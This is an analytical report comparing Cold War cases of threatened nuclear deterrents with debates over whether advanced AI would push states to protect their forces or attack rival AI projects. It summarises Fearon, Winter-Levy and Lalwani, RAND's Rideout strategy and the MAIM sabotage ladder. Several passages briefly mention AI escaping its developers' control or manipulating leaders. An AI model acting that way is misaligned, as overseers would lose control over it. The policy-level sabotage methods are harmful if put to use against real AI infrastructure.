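# Protecting a nuclear deterrent or striking first: the American, Soviet and Chinese cases and the threat from AI

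## Deterrents, disarming strikes and the three cases in outline

A nuclear deterrent consists of nuclear weapons that a state keeps so that a rival expects unacceptable damage if it attacks. It works only while enough of the weapons would survive an attack for the state to retaliate. Governments have at times feared that a rival would soon be able to destroy their weapons before anyone could fire them, or to kill or cut off the leaders who could give the order. Such a government can attack before the rival gains that ability. It can also make its forces harder to destroy, build more of them, improve its warning of an attack or negotiate limits on the rival's weapons.

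Three states that faced some version of this choice did not attack. The United States held back between 1949 and 1954, while the Soviet Union was acquiring an atomic arsenal. The Soviet Union did the same in the 1980s, when American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, and China has done so for decades while American weapons and sensors improved. The cases bear on a current dispute among analysts who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to put nuclear deterrents at risk again but disagree about whether a threatened government would show the same restraint.

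### How a second strike deters

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, attributes its power to the physical properties of the weapons. Nuclear weapons are small and therefore easy to hide, and each is so destructive that an attacker who misses a handful may still suffer a catastrophe. Missiles also get past most defences.

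An attacker who wants to escape retaliation therefore needs a disarming strike, a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Counterforce means aiming at an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A planner can work out fairly easily what a given arsenal would do to cities, because they stay where they are. The result of a counterforce attack is harder to predict, and no state simply has or lacks the capability for one. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, explained that the result depends on how well the victim has protected its weapons, how accurate the attacker's warheads are, who fires first, and whether the victim waits for the attack to land.

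Experts disagree about how much of an arsenal has to survive. Press describes optimists, among them Kenneth Waltz and McGeorge Bundy, who think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation deters most attackers. Pessimists want retaliation assured, because deterrence has to work on a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly every nuclear-armed government has sided with the pessimists about its own forces. One of President Kennedy's last recorded remarks on nuclear strategy gives the optimists some support. After a government study gave a figure of 30 million American casualties, higher than any he had heard before, he observed that preemption was "not possible for us" because of what Moscow could do in response, according to the National Security Archive (2019). But this support is limited, because 30 million casualties is far more than the loss of a city or two, and preemption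 stayed in the war plans as an option.

Surviving weapons may also fail to deter if nobody expects their owner to use them. Paul Nitze, a senior American strategist, argued that a Soviet strike could destroy much of the American land-based missile force with a small share of the Soviet warheads. He expected that an American president would then hesitate to retaliate, for fear that the Soviets would fire their remaining warheads at American cities. Bundy, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that no Soviet leader could count on that hesitation. Leitenberg noted that the dispute depended less on how many missiles would survive than on what each camp assumed the victim would decide afterwards.

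### What threatens a second strike

Accuracy matters most against missiles in silos, which are hardened underground launchers. Engineers measure it by "circular error probable", the radius within which half the warheads land. For an American Minuteman III missile in 1985, that radius was 183 metres. By Press's calculation, two of its warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying a silo that could withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. If the radius shrinks to about 120 metres, the chance rises to about 96%. With two warheads aimed at each of a hundred such silos, the average number left standing falls from 21 to 4.

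Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its yield, so if an attacker halves the miss distance, a warhead with one-eighth of the yield can destroy the same target. Smaller explosions, set off in the air, cause fewer civilian deaths and less fallout, and Press worries that this makes attackers less reluctant to strike. He expects conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones in part of such a strike.

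The defender can offset some of this by hardening its silos. In Leitenberg's example, a missile of moderate accuracy and yield threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one built to withstand 2,000. He also cautioned that such calculations assume stationary targets, and that nobody knows how reliable or accurate missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch. The 96% figure applies to one silo under stated assumptions and is not a forecast of how a war would go.

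The calculation for silos does not apply to forces that move or hide, as long as the attacker cannot find them. Press thinks that drones, radar satellites and AI that sorts the data they collect are making these forces easier to find. He writes that at times during the Cold War the United States was tracking all Soviet submarines, and that the Soviet command often did not know how exposed its submarines were.

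A state with vulnerable silos can also fire its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, which planners call launch on warning. Short flight times can leave too little time for this. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), an American panel that reviewed the Soviet case in 1990, reconstructed how much time Soviet leaders had. By 1983 Soviet radars and satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles and a little over 15 minutes' warning of submarine missiles heading for Moscow. Soviet calculations probably put the warning of a Pershing II strike on the capital at about 8 minutes. In most circumstances the leaders had perhaps ten minutes after confirming an attack to confer, agree and issue orders. Eight minutes from first detection would leave them almost no time to do so. PFIAB put the Pershing II's range at 1,800 kilometres,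 too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500.

Launch on warning is risky even with more time. The National Security Archive records that American warning systems produced a false alarm of a strategic attack on 9 November 1979, and that Nitze thought launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

Missile defence complements a first strike. A system that can stop ten missiles is little help against two hundred, but it may be enough if an earlier attack has left the victim with four. Press describes new American naval radars, 35 times as sensitive as older ones, that let a few ships defend a much larger area. He expects a shield good enough to stop some of the surviving missiles, but not an impenetrable one. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General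 Intelligence Race and International Security*, answers that the victim has many ways around a shield, such as decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably and smuggled bombs. American missile defences seem to have been one reason Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo.

An attacker can also leave most of the weapons alone and attempt decapitation, which means killing leaders or cutting their communications so that no order to retaliate goes out. Deterrence "depends on the message getting through", as the Los Angeles Times put it in *Panic at the Pentagon*. Leitenberg pointed out that a decapitation attack can be far smaller than one on the weapons. The Soviet Union was badly exposed to it because probably no more than three political leaders could authorise nuclear use. PFIAB judged that the arsenal would probably have gone unused if they had failed to act. Decapitation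 remains a threat, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* finds that better accuracy and sensing have made nuclear command systems in particular less survivable.

### Preventive war, preemption and preventive attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than fighting or yielding later, when its rival is stronger. Some Americans contemplated such a war against the Soviet Union after 1945. The historian Gentile found that the idea was widespread in that period, although leaders often advocated it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

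Preemption is striking first because the enemy's attack seems imminent. The American nuclear war plan of the early 1960s included an option to launch forces preemptively on "unequivocal strategic warning" of a coming Soviet or Chinese attack, according to a declassified history that Burr and Savranskaya (2009) describe in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. A government considering preemption may have only hours to decide because it fears a launch, whereas preventive war is a response to a feared trend, which may leave years for deliberation.

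People confuse preemption with planning to start a war. In the early 1990s, some analysts read East German records of military exercises as proof that the Warsaw Pact had planned to start a nuclear war. A Pentagon-sponsored study that Burr and Savranskaya published concluded that the exercises showed preemption, in which Soviet forces fired after seeing NATO prepare to fire.

Preventive attack is the widest term. It covers any attack, from covert sabotage to bombing, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Preventive war is its largest form, while Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a small example. The wider term matters for AI because a government that feared a rival's AI programme could sabotage a data centre without attacking the rival's missiles.

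### Survivability investment and hedging

Survivability investment is spending that helps nuclear forces and their command system survive an attack. Examples include mobile launchers, dispersed bases, hardened silos and backup communications. Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile forces because an attacker then has to solve two different problems, and the search for mobile launchers may take long enough to reveal the attack.

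Hedging is broader than survivability investment. It covers every response short of war to a feared loss of the deterrent, including survivability investment, a larger arsenal, better warning and arms control. One programme can serve several of these purposes, so survivability investment is easy to confuse with other kinds of hedging. A hundred extra bombers on the same few airfields enlarge an arsenal but do little to help it survive, while spreading the existing bombers over more airfields helps the arsenal survive without enlarging it. Extra weapons may also be good for counterforce, which gives the rival a reason to hedge too. To judge whether a frightened government chose protection, one therefore has to look at what it bought, because heavy spending on nuclear forces is poor evidence by itself.

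### The three cases

American leaders feared losing their nuclear lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The following June, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet forces could reach America only by one-way bomber flights or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Few expected this advantage to last. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts that Nitze led the drafting of a new national strategy between February and April 1950 and thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. Some officers and officials favoured war before the Soviet arsenal grew. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower did not start one, and American nuclear forces expanded enormously.

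Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe. Moscow regarded the plan as a threatening escalation, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. American analysts never agreed on how many Soviet leaders expected an attack. A 1987 intelligence estimate judged that the top leaders on the whole did not, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) concluded that at least some of them really feared one. The board's reconstruction suggests that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 that their war aims required, though optimists about deterrence would consider 1,500 ample. The Soviet Union improved its warning systems, built a backup called Perimeter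 for sending launch orders if the leadership was dead, and in 1987 signed a treaty that eliminated the Pershing II.

China has faced American forces that could destroy a small arsenal, perhaps without using nuclear weapons. The Hudson Institute judges that the United States has a clear lead in conventional precision strikes against such targets, and the Center for Global Security Research (2026) reports that American strategy still includes counterforce strikes to limit damage. For years China accepted a vulnerable arsenal. It has since put missiles on trucks, in tunnels and on submarines, and since 2020 it has built 320 silos in its northern deserts. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate its stockpile at about 620 warheads and think that no attacker could prevent retaliation by at least some of its missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* rates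 the force as significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect. Both judgments can be right, because some missiles could survive an attack even if fewer did than policymakers expect.

### Decline from strength and threat from weakness

In 1950 the United States was the stronger side and expected to lose its advantage. The Soviet Union and China feared an opponent that could disarm or decapitate them. The Soviet Union was strong by ordinary standards in 1983, but a KGB computer model comparing the superpowers rated its overall power in 1984 at 45% of America's, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB).

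Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, ties the preventive motive to leaders' belief that they are losing ground to a rising adversary. The motive's strength depends partly on how fast they expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up and how likely they think a later war is. This describes a state like the United States in 1950, which could do great harm to its rival at limited risk and expected the risk to grow.

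A state threatened by a stronger opponent may fear the future just as much but have no attack worth making. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, Burr and Savranskaya report. China's position is weaker still. Even the 1,500 warheads it would have by 2035, under an American projection that the Pentagon no longer repeats, would be less than half the current American stockpile as counted by Kristensen and colleagues. Soviet and Chinese restraint is therefore weaker evidence than American restraint of a preference for protecting a deterrent over striking first, since a state that cannot win by attacking has reason to hold back whatever it prefers. The greater danger from the weaker side is preemption during a crisis. In Soviet exercises, Soviet forces regularly struck just before an expected NATO nuclear attack, a practice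 that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board considered dangerous at a time of serious misperception.

A state that feared a rival's AI might be both strong enough to attack now and afraid of being disarmed later. Fearon doubts that AI could ever make a disarming strike reliable. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could provoke an attack even if the strike was technically impossible. The remaining questions are whether the three states chose not to attack because protection was a good enough answer or because their leaders had ruled out attack for other reasons, and whether the same reasons would apply if the threat came from AI.

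## The view that threatened states protect their deterrents and would do so again

Several analysts of nuclear strategy expect a government whose deterrent came under threat from AI to hedge, as the governments in the three cases did. They think a disarming strike would remain too uncertain for a leader to rely on, and the threatened state could repair its forces instead of attacking. James Fearon argues this in detail in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Fearon uses the term more broadly, for everything from current systems to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks), because others have predicted military revolutions from each.

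### What a lead in AI could buy

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's view that the sheer power of nuclear weapons mattered less than the ability they gave a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's ability to resist invasion depended on its forces, economy and allies. North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, would then have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. With nuclear weapons it is quite secure against invasion, and it has kept developing them despite American superiority.

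Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The stronger state can lose if it cares less about what is at stake.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, apply the same reasoning to a lead in AI. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on anything Moscow cares about enough. A country that AI had made far richer would face the same limit if it threatened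 a nuclear-armed rival's territory or the survival of the rival's government. Winter-Levy also expects the limit to hold for AI-assisted influence operations and cyberattacks, because states have had little success in coercing nuclear-armed opponents by such means.

If this is right, a state that is falling behind in AI only has to keep enough nuclear weapons safe to retaliate. It can do this at home, and the task is smaller than stopping or matching its rival's AI programme. But the argument depends entirely on the state still being able to retaliate after a first strike. Winter-Levy agrees that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, the leading state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

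### Why a disarming strike would be hard to trust

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, for the reasons already given. He starts his argument against the disarming strike with how many things would have to go right.

The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers (some possibly in the air) and any hidden stocks of weapons at roughly the same time. Sensors, missiles and people would have to carry out thousands of uncertain steps, and automating the human tasks would add hardware and software that could also fail.

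Fearon puts no numbers on this, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose an operation consists of 1,000 independent steps, all of which have to work, and each works 99.9% of the time. The whole operation then succeeds about 37% of the time. With 5,000 steps, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. A real plan could withstand some failures, since the attacker can aim several weapons at one target. But it would also be much harder to assess, because nobody would know whether a given step works 99.9% of the time or 90%.

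Fearon also argues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators run it every day and can correct what goes wrong. A leader considering a strike would have to rely on simulations, which rest on a great many assumptions. AI might improve the simulations or make them more misleading, and it would be very hard to tell which it had done.

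Winter-Levy sees the same difficulty in cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Testing malware on the real network might look like the start of a war, so an attacker would have to practise on a model built from whatever it knew about a very secret system. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. She doubts that the president would simply believe it, and even a president who did might not be certain enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

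The target can also make the attacker's problem worse. Fearon's list of countermeasures is long, and several of them exploit limits that he thinks even a superintelligent system would face:

- **Decoys.** Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that a defender can make the search for its weapons arbitrarily harder by multiplying decoys and other deceptions.
- **Randomised choices.** If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two plans, AI cannot predict the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. Presumably the same goes for the next hiding place of a missile launcher.
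- **Isolated networks.** A state can cut its nuclear command system off from outside networks much more rigorously than states do now, and can protect its radio messages with random codes printed on paper. Disabling the command system would in any case be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
- **Other hiding places and means of delivery.** A state could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the enemy's own country. If the oceans became transparent, it could move its missile submarines into a large lake, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

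Many of these measures need no advanced AI, such as the netting over roads and faster launchers that Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention. They add that killing a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. A state that wants to strike first must overcome all of this at once, and a single submarine it misses could carry as many as 200 warheads. How well such measures would work against much better AI is a technical question, and Winter-Levy stresses how uncertain the answers are.

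### From a better first strike to countermeasures

AI might also improve the odds of a first strike without making it reliable. Fearon argues that if one state gained AI while its rival's forces stayed the same, that state would have a more effective first strike and could expect less damage from retaliation. But he thinks that nuclear history suggests the rival would take countermeasures, and that their speed and effectiveness would depend on the rival's politics and organisations. In the meantime, he guesses that the stronger state would probably not attempt a premeditated strike, because a leader would seldom see gains worth the risk.

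The appeal of a partial improvement depends on how much of an arsenal must survive to deter an attack. Most academic specialists side with the optimists, according to Winter-Levy, because even the last 10% of a large arsenal would devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that reasons this way values a marginal gain more than Fearon's argument suggests, and its rival has more reason to worry about one.

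Most of Fearon's chapter is about what AI could do and which policies would make sense. He concludes that the fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, but a frightened government might not follow that advice. His prediction that threatened states will hedge rests mainly on a brief appeal to nuclear history, so it is only as strong as that history.

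Other reasons to expect restraint have little to do with protection. Winter-Levy recalls that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union. He credits ethical and political norms, since American leaders did not think the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to be the aggressors in a new war. He also expects leaders to give more weight to the danger of nuclear war than to the danger of losing a race for AGI, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad losing the race would be.

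*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two other reasons why a threatened state might not attack. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war in the past, but policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be infeasible. A government that held back for either reason might do nothing to protect its deterrent. Its restraint would fit the forecast that threatened states do not attack, but it would not show that they protect their deterrents instead. Restraint based on disbelief also seems fragile, since a striking demonstration of what AI can do could end it quickly.

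### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base their advice to the United States on a similar outlook. They worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is mainly to make the US AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as these emerge. They want the country to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course events take, and to have as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

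*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique that describes the strategy second-hand, lists measures that include hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, building in redundancy and protecting key personnel. It also lists two new government bodies: a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the development of countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI to monitor what rivals are building. According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller consider the strategy relatively cheap. They reject large-scale attacks on AI infrastructure of the kind associated with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

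Frelinger and Mueller say they were inspired by the strategic developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, another RAND analyst with a related proposal, is more explicit about the history. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to guaranteed retaliation. He writes that both sides explored weapons and doctrines for striking first, but that their senior political leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile. "Always" may be too strong, since preemption remained an option in American war plans.

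The Cold War analogy is a loose one, especially for the first part of the Rideout strategy. In the three cases, governments worried about their nuclear forces, which they could use to retaliate if the weapons survived an attack. The first part of the strategy protects the leading country's AI industry so that a rival sees less point in a preventive attack. This may persuade the rival that an attack would fail, but it does not by itself threaten the rival with anything, because a data centre that survives can only go on computing. The second part of the strategy, countering new military capabilities, is closer to what the threatened states did.

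Mueller had already weighed this kind of protection in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. Its advantage is that it relies on defences that already exist, not on threats or promises about the future. But the owner has to spend money and accept slower progress on AI in advance. An AI ecosystem can be attacked at many points, so a rival can choose one that the owner has left exposed. The approach also works only if attacking requires resources or carries risk, because sabotage that takes little of either may be worth trying even when it will probably fail.

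The unsigned critique also objects that Chinese leaders might see the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a technological monopoly, and that AI which improved itself fast enough could make a state strategically irrelevant however well it had protected itself. The second objection challenges the basis of the strategy, and how well it can be answered depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes decisive.

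Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that its practical benefits will often take years to arrive. If so, a lagging government would never face a single moment when it had to choose between attack and submission. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each makes its own more resilient. He reports that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

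### What the holders of this view concede

None of these analysts thinks that hedging is safe. Fearon writes that the steps states take to restore their second strike may create new dangers as well as costs. For example, a state that feared interference with its missiles in flight could program them beforehand and give up contact with them after launch. He calls this dangerous, and hiding nuclear weapons in an enemy's country would probably be at least as dangerous. Winter-Levy gives more ordinary examples. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that lets lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons is harder to decapitate but also runs a greater risk of an accidental launch. As each side builds more warheads and decoys in response to the other, expense and distrust both grow.

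Fearon also accepts that first-strike fears could cause a war. He thinks a planned attack is less of a danger than preemption driven by "reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or nascent war". A better first-strike capability makes those fears worse, and a state could hedge sensibly for years and still face them. The only remedy he sees is to make second-strike forces more robust, which he believes is possible.

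Winter-Levy concedes that a window of vulnerability would open if AI progress turned into military advantage faster than the threatened state could adapt. This concession weakens the forecast more than any other. A smaller window opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to respond to American tracking of its submarines, although the Americans never became able to disarm the Soviet Union. A very rapid advance in AI could open a wider one. Winter-Levy also expects some delay on the attacker's side, because armed forces need time to test new technology and change their plans.

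Some of these windows might be invisible to other states. They would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile defence, but might not notice if it started using AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects. A state that does not know about a threat has no reason to attack, but also no reason to repair its forces. A state that knows such hidden advances are possible may come to fear one that has not happened.

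Mazarr concedes that his forecast depends on what leaders believe. A government might be tempted to attack if a single decisive threshold came into view and it thought it was facing strategic defeat. Fearon admits that he has no answer to some imagined threats, such as AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he objects to reasoning from such threats. If AI might be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He means this as a reason to reject the premise, but a government that accepted the premise could conclude that it should attack.

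## The view that advanced AI would make attack the better choice

Other analysts think earlier threats to nuclear forces are a poor guide to the threat from AI. On their account, a government that feared disarmament by a rival's AI could not count on protecting its weapons, and might do better to attack the AI project before it succeeded. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI. They expect governments to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they want to turn those threats into a form of deterrence, without states bombing data centres.

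### Why a threatened state might not trust protection

The argument starts from how fast a lead in AI could grow. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for a stage at which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, so that each generation builds the next. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a small lead could then become decisive. The first country to automate AI research would get better systems, which would speed up the research again, and chips and algorithms have enormous room to improve. The country could use its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI work while it built up its industry and then its armed forces.

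Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get so far ahead. They noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a gap of months could become enormous once a recursion began. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the advantage might last for years or indefinitely. If they are right, a state that waited to see how serious the threat was might lose its chance to act.

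A second difficulty is that the state would not know what to protect its forces against. Soviet planners facing the Pershing II could estimate its range and flight time and design their warning systems and backup communications accordingly. Hendrycks and colleagues list some familiar dangers, such as better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, which Fearon's countermeasures address. But their list ends with "unknown unknowns", and Hendrycks and Khoja think the speed at which the leading state could invent and field new weapons matters more than any single weapon. A government might spend years moving its submarines to safer waters and then face a weapon that made the move pointless. This argument is hard to refute because it isn't about a specific weapon, and Fearon refuses to reason from such premises for the same reason.

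Protecting missiles would also not reduce the danger that a rival loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival could control it. A state with a perfectly safe deterrent would still have this reason to attack. None of the three historical cases had a close equivalent, since an American missile in West Germany was dangerous to Moscow mainly if Americans decided to fire it.

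An AI project looks much easier to attack than a nuclear arsenal. The largest data centres are big, hot and hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, expanding the site tenfold later would be nearly impossible, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

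An attack on data centres also doesn't have to be as complete as a disarming strike, because a missed data centre cannot fire back, while a single missed submarine may destroy the attacker's cities. But the victim would still have all its nuclear weapons and could retaliate with them.

This matters most for the weaker side. A weaker nuclear power could hope to cripple an AI project, whereas the Soviet Union and China could not hope to cripple the American arsenal they faced. Its own deterrent would also still work when it attacked, and fear of that deterrent would limit how hard the victim hit back. If the state expected AI to make its deterrent ineffective, it would have a reason to attack before that happened.

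### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues build their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on these vulnerabilities. If every major power can disable a rival's AI project, and everyone knows that it would do so to stop a bid for dominance, they expect no state to make the bid. They think that this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. The possible attacks form a ladder:

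1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies get into AI developers' messages, phones and buildings and learn what to target.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, the chips or the model itself, so that months of training produce a mediocre system. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. This rung also includes stealing the finished model.
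3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, such as strikes on many data centres or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes it easier to pass off sabotage as bad luck.

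Hendrycks and Khoja also propose ways to stop escalation from leading to war. States should explain in advance what they would do and when, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

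The advice on fortification is the opposite of what Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their Rideout strategy, although both proposals borrow from the Cold War. Mazarr, who credits guaranteed retaliation with keeping the nuclear peace, objects that MAIM turns the threat to strike first into a permanent policy. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this description, writing that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation and MAIM on "AI preemption", and that the comparison between the two was only a teaching aid. Their "preemption" is what this report calls preventive attack, since it aims at a future capability. MAIM is therefore poor support for the idea that AI will not change the logic of a second strike, because it keeps the peace only if states are ready to attack first and their rivals know it.

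Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to react in this way to an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. They doubt that Beijing would wait quietly for the result, since satellites could easily spot the site. As historical support, they note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the examples show that a feared shift in power makes people consider attacking, but not that governments usually go through with it.

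### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to make a related point about why waiting may feel unsafe. In the model, two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays the cost of development and wins a large prize if the AI turns out to be safe. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whichever one deployed it. Tan calls deploying first "preemption", but neither state attacks the other in the model.

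Suppose, for illustration, that development costs 10, the prize is worth 60, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. The state that deploys first can expect to gain 30 from the prize, lose 50 from the possible catastrophe and spend 10 on development, for a total of minus 30. The state that holds back gets no prize but faces the same possible catastrophe, so it can expect minus 50. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so.

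With these numbers, a state deploys whenever the prize is worth more than 20, although deployment is worth its risks only when the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If the harm from the catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which both states act against their own interests, without discouraging either from deploying, because it harms the state that deploys and the state that waits equally.

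Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival fears retaliation. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. The loser of an AGI race cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it in every field, and holding back does not protect it if the winner's AI goes wrong.

The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the loser is left with almost nothing. In Tan's model, the pressure to deploy first weakens as the loser's share of the prize grows, and it disappears when the two sides share equally. A nuclear deterrent that survived the winner's AI might also partly relieve this pressure, since it would let the loser keep its territory and government. Anyone who assumes that losing leaves a state helpless must therefore already believe that AI can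 defeat nuclear deterrence, which Fearon denies.

The second assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably choose caution if the danger from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

Players in Tan's model can only deploy or hold back, so it does not directly show whether a state should attack a rival. But it may help explain why a state too far behind to deploy first might look for a third option. Tan expects such a state to rush out an unsafe system in self-defence if it learns that its rival is close to success. Sabotage would be an alternative, and would also remove the danger from the rival's AI. But an attack might start a nuclear war, and because the state could avoid that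 risk by not attacking, the risk does not cancel out when the two choices are compared. A government could therefore accept Tan's model and still decide that an attack was too dangerous.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in a single round both sides choose sabotage. Adding AI-derived "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In Tan's model, by contrast, shared danger does not restrain the players. Both results depend on their assumptions, and neither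 model shows which assumptions real leaders would share.

### Would sabotage work for long enough?

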